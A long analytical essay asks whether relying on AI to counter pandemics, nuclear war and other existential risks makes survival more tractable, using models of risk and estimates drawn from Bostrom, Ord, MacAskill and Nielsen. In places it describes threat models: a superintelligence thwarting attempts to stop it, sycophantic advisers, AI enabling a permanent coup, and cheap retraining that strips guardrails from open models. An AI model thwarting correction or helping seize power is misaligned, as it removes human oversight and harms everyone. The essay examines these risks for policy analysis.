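# Whether concentrating existential risk into AI alignment makes it more tractable

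## The argument, the worry and the terms they use

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are common examples. Advanced AI is another, but it may also be a defence against the others, and people disagree about whether using it that way would make humanity safer. For example, a government might rely on one AI system for advice about pandemics, nuclear crises and new technologies. The system would watch hospital data and recommend when to close the borders, judge whether a radar signal is an attack or a fault, and advise ministers on which lines of biotechnology to license or ban. Before the government relied on the AI, a mistake by its virologists had no effect on its missile-warning officers. Now safety from all three dangers depends on the AI being trustworthy.

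Some writers think concentrating existential risk into AI alignment would be good news, since people could then put their effort into a single problem. Others would rather face several partly managed dangers than one that nobody has under control. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use a few words loosely.

### The basic terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and it covers more than extinction. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) also counts permanent stagnation, a mature civilisation with flaws that nobody can repair, and the later ruin of a civilisation that had begun well. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described two outcomes short of extinction in an interview with Andy Fitch. In one, a catastrophe damages the environment so badly that people can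 never be more than foragers again. In the other, a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove takes over the world. A war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would fall outside the definition if the survivors' descendants rebuilt. An AI adviser could therefore save millions of people from ordinary epidemics and leave existential risk almost unchanged.

AI alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their designers or users intend, or what is good, depending on the target chosen. The stock example of failure comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which a well-meaning team makes a mistake in an AI's goal system and the AI turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Choosing the target is also difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) asks what an AI should do if its developers have told it to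 obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President then gives an order that may be unconstitutional.

AI trustworthiness is broader than alignment. For people to rely on an AI, it must be aligned, competent, honest about its limits and secure against tampering. The government's adviser could want exactly what ministers want and still misjudge a pathogen unlike any in its training data. It could also present a guess about that pathogen as settled fact, or an enemy could alter the system without anyone noticing. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that an adviser could be sycophantic, biased towards confirming what the politician already believes. An AI could have this bias even if it were aligned in the narrow sense of reliably doing what its user asks.

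Relocation of risk means relying on AI to survive the other risks, so that the danger then lies in the AI proving untrustworthy. The "other risks" are all existential risks except those that come from relying on AI that proves untrustworthy. For example, if a government dismisses its missile-warning officers once AI has taken over their work, a false alarm can still start a war, but whether it does now depends on how well the AI interprets radar data. Relocation comes in degrees, so a government that keeps its officers and checks the AI's judgement against theirs has relocated only part of the risk.

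*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, traces the distinction between state risks and step risks to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, without any effort at deflection, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear war is a man-made example, since every further year with armed missiles adds to the total risk. A step risk comes from a single transition, and its size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. Writers on the subject most often give the example of the arrival of the first superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field.

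Relocation looks attractive when it exchanges state risks for a step risk, because the danger ends once a society gets through the step. Whether AI risk is a step risk is open to dispute. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive risk, which comes in one overwhelming event, from accumulative risk, which builds up through many smaller harms. The government's adviser could pose either kind. If the main danger is a fatal flaw present on the day of the handover, the risk is a step risk. If enemies can tamper with the system in any year of its use, relying on it is a state risk, which grows with time as the risk of nuclear war did.

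The same issue arises on a longer scale in the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The idea is often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that quickly invent world-altering technology and then either learn to restrain it or perish. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much the expected value of the future depends on whether the risk falls. In his simplest model, every century has the same value and the risk never changes. If that risk is 20 per cent a century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as a single century; at 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis has weak support. The researcher Carl Shulman, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry, defends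 it with seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. One is that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things". Others include cheap ways of detecting and sterilising pathogens and the settlement of space, so on Shulman's account AI is not the only way to reduce the risk.

### The argument for concentration

Set out in steps, the optimistic case runs as follows.

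1. Trustworthy AI would remove most of the other risks.
2. Making AI trustworthy is one problem.
3. Effort on one problem goes further than the same effort spread over many.
4. Therefore, relocating the other risks onto AI makes humanity's survival more tractable.

The claim about removal has the most explicit support. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that an aligned superintelligence could advise on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. This is close to the adviser's job in the opening case. Bostrom made a similar claim in 2003, using nanotechnology as the example. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the claim about removal only in part, since some dangers will arrive before any such AI exists.

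It is hard to show that making AI trustworthy is a single problem. Protecting a system from foreign hackers takes different skills from teaching it to admit ignorance about a new virus, and success at one is no evidence of success at the other. A defender could reply that these tasks still have more in common than virology and arms control do. The claim that concentrating effort helps is appealing because one discovery can sometimes serve every use. For example, a method that reliably exposed dishonest advice would help with both pandemics and missiles. However, as more people join a field, it may run out of good projects.

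MacAskill and Moorhouse report, and reject, a closely related view that is common among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, humanity either fails at alignment and permanently loses power, or succeeds and uses AI to solve everything else. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky and Beth Barnes, both AI safety researchers, as sources for the idea that outcomes are all or nothing. Someone can believe that everything depends on alignment and be terrified by it, as Yudkowsky is. Bostrom notes in the 2026 paper that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom and want a global ban on advanced AI. If superintelligence is coming, the all-or-nothing view gives people a reason to work on alignment, but no reason to be glad that everything depends on it. The argument for concentration needs its claims about effort and about a single problem to supply that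 reason.

### The worry

The pessimistic case starts from the same relocation.

1. Nobody has solved the problem of making advanced AI trustworthy.
2. If the AI on which survival depends proves untrustworthy, the failure is total.
3. People already managed the other risks in part, and one safeguard could fail while the rest held.
4. Therefore, relocation exchanges several partly managed risks for one unsolved problem, and makes survival less secure.

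Ord told Fitch that people who work directly on alignment have found it much harder than one might have thought, and that some of them are among the leading voices of concern about existential risk. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises a stronger doubt, objecting that the paper assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established in theory. If they cannot, concentrating on alignment would put all the effort into a problem with no solution, which is worse than a lack of progress so far.

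The claim that failure is total relies on the idea of a single point of failure, the engineering term for a part whose failure brings down the whole system because nothing else can do its work. Bostrom's 2003 paper describes the extreme case, a first superintelligence that has no rival and can thwart any attempt to stop it from pursuing its top goal. Nobody could learn from such a failure. Ord told Fitch more generally that humanity has mostly learned by trial and error, and that an existential catastrophe allows no second trial. The adviser in the opening case is less powerful, and how total its failure would be depends on which safeguards the government has kept. For example, officers who still watch the radar can overrule a bad reading. A second AI from the same developer may be a poor substitute for them, because a hidden flaw shared by both systems could make them fail together. Engineers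 call this a common-cause failure.

People managed some of the dispersed risks better than others. Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that humanity has survived natural dangers for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with the new risks that humans create, which he thought made up the great bulk of the total. For example, an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone has never tested any government's defences. The old risks were also less separate than the worry implies. Ord estimated in the interview that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century, because such a war makes several other dangers worse. So the worry is strongest where the old safeguards had a real record and independent staff, and weaker for threats that nobody was managing well.

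### What tractability measures

The two conclusions are compatible, because relocation could make survival more tractable but less secure.

Tractability has a fairly exact meaning among people who compare causes in order to decide where to give money or work. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, a project that looked for good giving opportunities. Owen Cotton-Barratt put it into formal terms in late 2014, in a version that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later presented. It has three factors:

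- Importance is the good that comes from solving each further per cent of the problem.
- Tractability is how many per cent of the problem people solve for each 1 per cent by which resources grow.
- Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker or dollar enlarges those resources.

Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness gives the good that one more worker or dollar does, because the percentages cancel. Suppose a field spends $100 million a year and a donor adds $10 million, an increase of 10 per cent. If the new money solves 2 per cent of the problem, tractability is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. In a field that already spends $1 billion, the same gift is an increase of only 1 per cent, because that field is less neglected. Neither tractability nor neglectedness depends on how much good a full solution would do, so a huge problem can still be hopeless.

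Relocation raises the importance of making AI trustworthy almost by definition, since more of humanity's survival now depends on each per cent of the problem that researchers solve. If donors respond by moving their money there, the field also becomes less neglected, and each new dollar increases its funding by a smaller percentage. Neither effect makes the problem easier. The argument that AI safety work achieves more because so much now depends on it is an argument about importance. The conclusion about tractability follows only if the "problem" is existential risk as a whole and the "resources" are everything people spend on reducing it. The claim is then that, after relocation, a given percentage increase in that spending removes a larger share of the total risk.

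### Three separate questions

Whether relying on AI lowers total existential risk depends on three quantities, all measured over the same period, such as a century. Let *a* be the chance that reliance on AI ends in existential catastrophe, *q* the chance of existential catastrophe from other risks without AI help, and *r* the share of *q* that remains when trustworthy AI helps. A society faces *q* if it does without AI help; if it relies on AI, it faces *a* and, should the AI prove trustworthy, a remaining risk of *r* times *q*. If *q* were 10 per cent and *r* one fifth, that remaining risk would be 2 per cent.

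Published estimates do not match these terms exactly. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical, and that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. Those totals include risk from AI, so they do not give q directly. A pathogen that terrorists design with an AI model counts towards q rather than a, even though AI is involved, because the harm does not come from anyone's misplaced reliance on the model.

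Concentrating risk can make each unit of effort reduce risk by more while leaving society less safe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reliance on AI raises total risk from 10 to 15 per cent. A research programme then lowers it to 12 per cent, whereas the same money spent on the separate risks would have lowered the original 10 per cent to 9. Effort is three times as productive in percentage points, but society faces a 12 per cent risk instead of 9. Conversely, reliance might cut total risk from 10 per cent to 4 and leave a remainder that no one knows how to reduce. Survival would then be more likely, but further work on the risk would achieve less.

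Whether a society should rely on AI at all also depends on its alternatives, including waiting. Relying on AI today might be better than never relying on it, but worse than relying on it in ten years, after more safety work. Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* examines this trade-off, weighing the one-off danger of deploying a superintelligent system against the background danger that accumulates during a delay.

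The acceptable level of risk also depends on whose interests count. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now and supposes that success would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. On those figures, an immediate launch lengthens the average life as long as the chance that AI kills everyone stays below about 97 per cent. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations will set the limit far lower, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

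Individual actors make the choice, not humanity as a whole, and Binder points out that most of them care more about their own survival than about humanity's. A government under threat of nuclear attack is more likely to be destroyed in a given year than humanity is, so it has reason to accept a larger chance of AI catastrophe than would be best for everyone. The government in the opening case could decide to rely on its AI adviser some years before the rest of the world would want it to, and be right to do so given its own interests.

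## How much of the other risk trustworthy AI would remove

A government considering whether to rely on its AI adviser needs an estimate of *r*, the share of the other risks that would remain if the adviser were trustworthy. *r* is an average over very different dangers, weighted by their size. An AI that prevented asteroid strikes and did nothing else would leave *r* close to 1, because asteroids make up so little of *q*.

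The EA Forum entry lists seven reasons for expecting the risk to approach zero, taken from a September 2022 comment by Carl Shulman. They describe a society that has already become safe, and only two mention AI. The other five concern wealth, machinery and places to live. AI might bring these sooner, but somebody would still have to pay for and build them.

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt discuss nearer-term steps. Some of the tools they want, such as forecasting systems and automated fact-checkers, would help people see a danger coming. Others would help rivals agree on a response, by assisting with negotiations or checking that everyone keeps to a treaty. The rest would address particular dangers, for instance by monitoring for new pathogens. A gap at any of these stages can leave the risk unchanged, since even a perfect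 forecast of a war does little good if neither side will sign an agreement.

### Advice and action

The adviser in the opening case could give correct advice and still change nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that the American medicines regulator held a key meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because its rules require 15 days' public notice. Better advice would not have shortened the notice period. They also observe that officials could already listen to impartial experts, but many choose advisers because they know them personally, trust their loyalty or share their ideology.

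A superintelligence that acts could run the vaccine factories itself, without having to persuade anybody. The last of Shulman's reasons seems to need an AI that acts, because it has the same AI police systems enforcing treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Forethought suggests something more limited, that sufficiently robust AI systems could have the power to enforce certain treaty provisions. Giving an AI such powers could lower *r* a lot, and more than any other step would. But it is also likely to raise *a*, because an untrustworthy AI would be far more dangerous with these powers.

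### Natural hazards

Shulman expects wealth and technology to make humanity immune to natural disasters. Two other reasons on the list still apply if that fails. Short local supply chains could regrow after a disruption, and a disaster on Earth would not reach settlements in space. An AI could calculate asteroid orbits more precisely or notice the signs of an eruption sooner, but people or robots would still have to build telescopes and spacecraft and store food for years of bad harvests.

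Wealth may reduce the other risks more than forecasting does. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people spend a larger share of their income on avoiding catastrophe as they get richer. Their reasoning starts from ordinary risk aversion: most people would refuse a bet that was equally likely to raise or cut their wealth by the same percentage, and they become more willing to pay for a longer life as their incomes rise. An AI-driven boom could therefore lower several risks even if nobody asked an AI about them. But if AI's dangers arrive before the boom, society will face them with today's level of caution.

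### Engineered pandemics

AI can help a good deal in detecting outbreaks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes deep-learning methods that identify viral and bacterial sequences in samples, and computer-optimised networks for testing wastewater. It also describes EVEscape, a model that ranks mutations by their potential to escape immunity before they become common. Biased sampling, incomplete reference databases and patchy coverage can mislead all such systems, so the review recommends using AI alerts alongside laboratory tests, field investigation and expert judgement. AI also cannot analyse sewage that a city does not sample.

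Where samples exist, the shortage is increasingly of people who can interpret them. *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026) tested AI agents on this work, with tasks in seven categories ranging from classifying organisms to recognising genetic engineering. As of July 2026, the agents were not yet reliable, but they may improve quickly because AI has been getting better at this kind of task.

The value of a warning depends on what people can do with the time it gives them. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a repost of the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina's newsletter, predicts that AI will help decipher a new virus, design a vaccine faster and get it into mass production sooner. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering, also expects AI tools in biology to deliver cures before harms. Kaelber nevertheless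 calls the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses the cornerstone of defence, and most of that ability is ordinary public health.

The remaining measures are physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling advanced protective equipment and far-ultraviolet lamps, which disinfect indoor air. They warn that without very substantial preparations, one release of a sufficiently bad pathogen could kill most people on Earth. Shulman proposes cheap and ubiquitous detection, barriers and sterilisation. Forethought adds screening systems to stop malicious customers from having a pandemic virus synthesised. An AI adviser could recommend all of these measures on its first day, but they would not reduce the risk until electricians had fitted the lamps and DNA synthesis companies had started checking their customers.

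### Nuclear war

Trustworthy AI may reduce the risk of nuclear war most by enabling agreements that rivals cannot make now. Forethought gives the example of a treaty that all sides would welcome if they could trust one another to keep it. AI could improve monitoring or serve as an arms inspector that sees secret sites without leaking what it saw. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI delegates that negotiate with full knowledge of each side's secrets, report only the agreed deal and forget everything else.

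Both sides have to trust the AI inspector. A Chinese general has little reason to trust an American model's findings, however well aligned the model is with the Americans who built it. Each government would want to examine the system, but a government that knows how the inspector works can fool it more easily. Even after a treaty, the warheads stay dangerous until technicians dismantle them.

Humanity might also recover from a war, so preventing war is not the only way to reduce this part of *q*. Shulman expects advanced technology to protect countries outside the war from the effects of a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and harvests fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a catastrophic nuclear winter is unlikely even after a full exchange with today's arsenals. They worry more about future arsenals, because if AI and robots multiplied the world's industrial base many times over,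 states could multiply their warheads by a similar factor.

AI could also shorten the time for decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that even a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and far riskier course. An AI adviser could prepare options within the 20 minutes, but the president would still have to understand them and choose. Rapid progress could also give states more reason to strike first. A state that develops effective missile defence no longer fears retaliation, and a rival that sees this coming may attack before the defence is ready. The net effect on *r* is hard to predict, because AI might prevent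 some accidental wars but make deliberate ones more likely.

### Technologies nobody has foreseen

People can already imagine some future weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that enough beetle-sized armed drones to kill everyone alive would fit inside one large aircraft hangar. They also discuss machines that could build objects atom by atom, including non-biological viruses. But few people in 1925 could have named the main dangers of the following century, and a society that went through a century of comparable change in ten years would be no better at predicting the dangers ahead.

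Forecasting dangers is an obvious use of AI here, and there is some evidence that foresight can be enough to prevent them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules, and they might spread unchecked because immune systems would fail to recognise them. Nielsen recounts in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that scientists who had been working towards elements of mirror life joined in publishing a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. But only a small number of specialists could do that work, and they listened. If a few thousand hobbyists had been able to do it, one careless or malicious person could have ignored the warning.

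For dangers of that sort, Forethought proposes AI monitoring that could check whether anyone is building a weapon without exposing everything else they do. This is probably the most effective item on the list against unknown technologies, because it doesn't require knowing in advance which one will be lethal. But it would also be a system for watching everybody, and Forethought itself warns that tools for coordination could help a small group gain and keep power.

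### Whether other preparation can wait

If AI could do so much to reduce these dangers, working on them now may seem pointless. MacAskill and Moorhouse frame the all-or-nothing view as a dilemma about timing. On this view, preparing for anything except alignment is futile if superintelligence is misaligned and unnecessary if it is aligned, so that preparation can wait.

They accept this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching by hand for new drug candidates today helps only until it does. They also expect nanotechnology, and technology that lets people reshape their own or their children's preferences, to arrive late in any burst of AI-driven progress. Preparing for those now therefore has limited value, though they would like a few people to build expertise.

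The half of the dilemma about aligned AI assumes that help arrives no later than the problem, but often it will arrive later. AI might disrupt public reasoning before anyone has an AI that can competently govern the disruptive AI. A group of people might also use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since a takeover is surely easier when the AIs are assisting humans who already hold considerable power. After such a coup, nobody else could use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the people who staged the coup would control it. In other cases, the remedy is to deliberately postpone the problem. For example, countries could agree, at least for a time, not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that they have superintelligent help when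 they decide who gets what.

Other problems come late but can be solved only early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how many drones armies build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027; the last significant one has barely changed in nearly 60 years. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed up the talks much. Training or replacing people also takes years, which matters because the people who hold office or run AI companies when superintelligence appears will decide what to use it for.

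People will also make some bargains only while they do not know who will win. The United States and China could each promise now that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's resources to a 20 per cent chance of having them all. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. Similarly, nearly all Americans might agree today that no individual or tiny group should be able to seize the government, but a person who can see that AI is about to make him powerful will be harder to persuade.

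Finally, work done today could affect how useful superintelligent help is. It could bring the help sooner, by collecting the data that a particular tool needs or by removing procurement rules that keep civil servants from using the best models. It could also change what kind of help AI gives. An AI adviser might explain to a politician how to stay in office at any cost, or it might refuse and advise only on goals that benefit society. And today's work could change who gets help, whether the heads of a few AI companies, the leaders of one country or almost everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design a bioweapon.

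Forethought argues that when AI is improving fast, a protective tool that arrives a few months sooner may arrive before the danger it protects against. Speeding up a useful tool also needs no one's permission, whereas delaying a harmful one usually requires many developers to agree. Forethought suggests that perhaps 30 per cent of people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

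These replies defeat the claim that everything but alignment can wait. They are less informative about the size of *r*, because MacAskill and Moorhouse define "grand challenges" broadly enough to include anything that changes the expected value of the future by one part in a thousand. A technology that let a regime permanently seize 1 per cent of all resources would qualify, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. The replies about pathogens, war and coups before capable help exists bear most directly on *r*. How much of *q* lies in that period depends largely on how long it lasts. A shorter period leaves fewer chances for an early catastrophe, but also less time for treaties and training.

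### Dangers that aligned AI can increase

The same technological progress that helps reduce other risks also gives people new ways to do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a burst of AI-driven technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. Where this extra risk enters the calculation depends on who causes it. If companies and other countries will build powerful AI whatever the government does, the risk from new weapons counts towards *q*, and *r* reflects how much of that larger risk the government's own AI removes. If the government's programme is what spreads the ability to make those weapons, the extra risk counts towards *r*, which could then be greater than 1.

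Biology shows the problem most clearly, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to create a bioweapon (Chivers, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, 2026). People have started to try this, and Portside lists five cases that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026, including attempts to help bird flu spread between mammals and to make toxins more harmful. Anthropic banned the accounts involved.

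Estimates of how much this adds are rough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 successful generalist forecasters on the yearly chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

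Doing well on a test is different from growing a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks attempting the laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group and 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed all three core tasks, which was not a statistically significant difference. Forecasters had expected 12 and 27 per cent respectively. After they saw the results, their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, novices who could consult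 several models for up to 13 hours matched or beat experts on some computer-based tasks.

So in mid-2025 hands-on work still held amateurs back, but it would be unwise to count on that for long. The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and the forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would move their outbreak estimate to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised success from 5 to 25 per cent. Kaelber notes that about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins worked as intended at a typical binding task in 2022, and about half did by 2025, so a small team can now attempt what used to need a large one. But Kaelber also thinks that AI cannot yet invent wholly new viruses, and that nobody can manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain.

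Safeguards look most promising in the supply chain. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent in a world where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. They lowered that to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users from tricking models into helping and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures would undo about nine tenths of the increase. The first makes AI harder to misuse, but the second is a legal duty on suppliers, which a society could neglect while doing excellent work on alignment. None of these numbers measures existential risk, since an epidemic had to kill only 100,000 people to count.

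Seizure of power is worse in one respect, because alignment can make it easier. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can desert. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime that replaces them with AI that always follows the ruler's orders. It could keep a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and replace its workforce with fresh copies indefinitely. Such an AI might be trustworthy in every way the ruler needs, and the result could be the permanent tyranny that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. A developer could instead build an AI that refused to help with a coup. That is partly a question of choosing a different target for alignment, and the developer would have to want that target before gaining the power it protects against.

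### Nielsen's objection

Michael Nielsen makes the most general argument that alignment would not remove the other risks. He thinks artificial superintelligence is dangerous because of the power it confers, whoever wields it. His argument starts from what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody knows of one, but if any exist, superintelligence would find them much sooner than unaided scientists would.

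Nielsen argues that guardrails do not solve this because deep knowledge has good and bad uses that people cannot separate. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and medicine and also to the atomic bomb. Building a system that understands the world as well as possible is a clear goal, but building one that withholds dangerous truths requires people to agree on which truths are dangerous. Armies and open-source developers will disagree about this, and some will withhold nothing. Guardrails are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt in which retraining an open model for a few hundred dollars made it give far more help with pandemic agents. Some groups would use such help. The leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, were trying to bring about the apocalypse, and police found that the cult had enough sarin nerve agent to kill more than four million people.

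Nielsen also argues that alignment research can do harm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted products in history, and so helped start the race towards superintelligence. Companies will pay for this kind of alignment because customers want it. Nielsen would therefore prefer additional people to work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies, because the market supplies too little of both.

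Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best reply is that people have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, and can continue to do so by screening DNA orders, watching laboratories and using AI to help. Someone in 5000 BCE might have expected disaster if told that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, yet laws and institutions improved. Nielsen grants all this, but doubts that institutions will keep up when capabilities jump. Defence can also cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for free, while the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion.

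The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes raised a different objection, that if events lead to a singleton (a single superintelligence with no rival), then aligning it is the goal after all. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, which companies will fund anyway. That answer addresses what an extra researcher should do, but mostly doesn't rebut Byrnes's point about the outcome. An aligned singleton could forbid recipes for ruin and enforce the ban, much as Shulman's AI police would. A defender of alignment might add that a well-aligned superintelligence would foresee which inventions human institutions could not cope with, and decline to develop them.

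Declining to develop them is not enough if a rival's system will do it anyway, so Nielsen's objection still applies here. If many owners have superintelligences, the aligned ones protect humanity only if they can stop the others, or if the owners agree on rules that somebody enforces. The objection therefore shows that a low *r* depends on enforcement as well as alignment, not that *r* must be high. Enforcement on that scale needs either a very good treaty or a very powerful enforcer.

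### Putting figures on *r*

Nobody has measured *r*, but an invented example can show how the arguments affect estimates of it. Suppose *q* is 10 per cent over a century and equals the sum of its parts.

| Danger | Without AI help | With advice only | With an aligned superintelligence that acts | What the reduction depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | Telescopes, spacecraft, food stores |
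| Engineered pandemics | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | Lamps, masks and DNA screening already in place |
| Nuclear war | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Rivals accepting the same inspector |
| Unforeseen technologies | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | Monitoring that reaches everyone |
| Seizure of power | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Who commands the AI |
| Total (per cent) | 10.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 | |

Advice alone gives an *r* of 0.8 here, and a superintelligence that acts gives 0.35. But nobody will have the superintelligence for the whole century. If 40 per cent of the danger falls before it arrives, and people have only advice until then, *r* is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.35, or 0.53. If the superintelligence arrives sooner, so that only 20 per cent of the danger falls before it, *r* drops to 0.44. Whether 0.44 is low enough depends on *a*.

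Nielsen's objection applies to the figures in the superintelligence column. If groups without guardrails can use superintelligences of their own and nobody can stop them, the risks from pandemics and unforeseen technologies might stay at 4.0 and 2.9, and *r* would be 0.91. If AI that obeys whoever commands it doubled the chance of a permanent tyranny, that alone would raise *r* from 0.35 to 0.55.

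Preparation that needs no AI can raise *r* even though it makes people safer with or without AI. Suppose a programme of masks and lamps halved the pandemic risk to 2.0 without AI, and 0.4 remained with a superintelligence. Then *q* would fall to 8 and the total remaining risk to 3.4, but *r* would rise from 0.35 to about 0.43 because AI would have less risk left to remove. A society can therefore have a low *r* simply because it neglected other preparation. In the table, more than half of the risk remaining with a superintelligence comes from the seizure of power, which better vaccines and arms inspections would not prevent.

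## When one large risk is better than many smaller ones

The advice not to put all your eggs in one basket assumes that dropping one basket leaves the eggs in the others intact. A farmer who carries ten baskets, with a 2 per cent chance of dropping each, will almost certainly get home with most of the eggs. Existential risks are different because humanity has to survive every pandemic, war and new technology, and surviving nine dangers is no help if the tenth is fatal. Humanity is like a farmer who would lose all the eggs by dropping any one basket, and who would therefore want to carry as few baskets as possible.

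The advice not to put all your eggs in one basket still applies to the things people want to preserve. A settlement on Mars might survive a disaster on Earth, and two safeguards against a pathogen are better than one, provided they don't fail together. But spreading the danger over many sources doesn't make anyone safer.

### How separate risks add up

Suppose a government knows the size of each danger but not how the dangers are related. It can still put limits on the chance that at least one of them strikes. That chance cannot be smaller than the largest single risk, because the largest risk alone would produce it. It also cannot be larger than the sum of the risks, because adding them up counts some futures twice, namely those in which two dangers strike. For risks *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

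largest *p* ≤ chance that at least one strikes ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Ten risks of 2 per cent each combine to a total risk of between 2 and 20 per cent, depending on how they overlap. The total is 2 per cent if the ten catastrophes always coincide, and 20 per cent if no two of them can happen in the same future. If the risks are independent, humanity has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each one and a chance of 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7 per cent, of surviving all ten, so the total risk is 18.3 per cent.

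Suppose this society could replace its ten risks of 2 per cent with a single risk of 10 per cent. If the old risks were independent, the exchange would cut the total risk from 18.3 to 10 per cent, though officials who had each been responsible for a 2 per cent danger might well be appalled by one five times as large. If the ten catastrophes always coincided, however, the exchange would raise the total risk from 2 to 10 per cent.

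Real risks are somewhere in between. A war between great powers, for example, could lead to both the release of an engineered pathogen and reckless work on new weapons. If the size of each risk is fixed, such links lower the total risk, because more of the catastrophes occur in the same possible futures. Trading these risks for a single 10 per cent risk remains worthwhile unless the overlap brings their total below 10 per cent.

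### When a society can decline the gamble

Relying on AI does not replace the other risks completely, since a share *r* of them remains. A society that relies on AI has to avoid the AI catastrophe, which it does with probability 1 − *a*, and then has to survive what is left of the other risks. Its total risk is

*a* + (1 − *a*)*rq*

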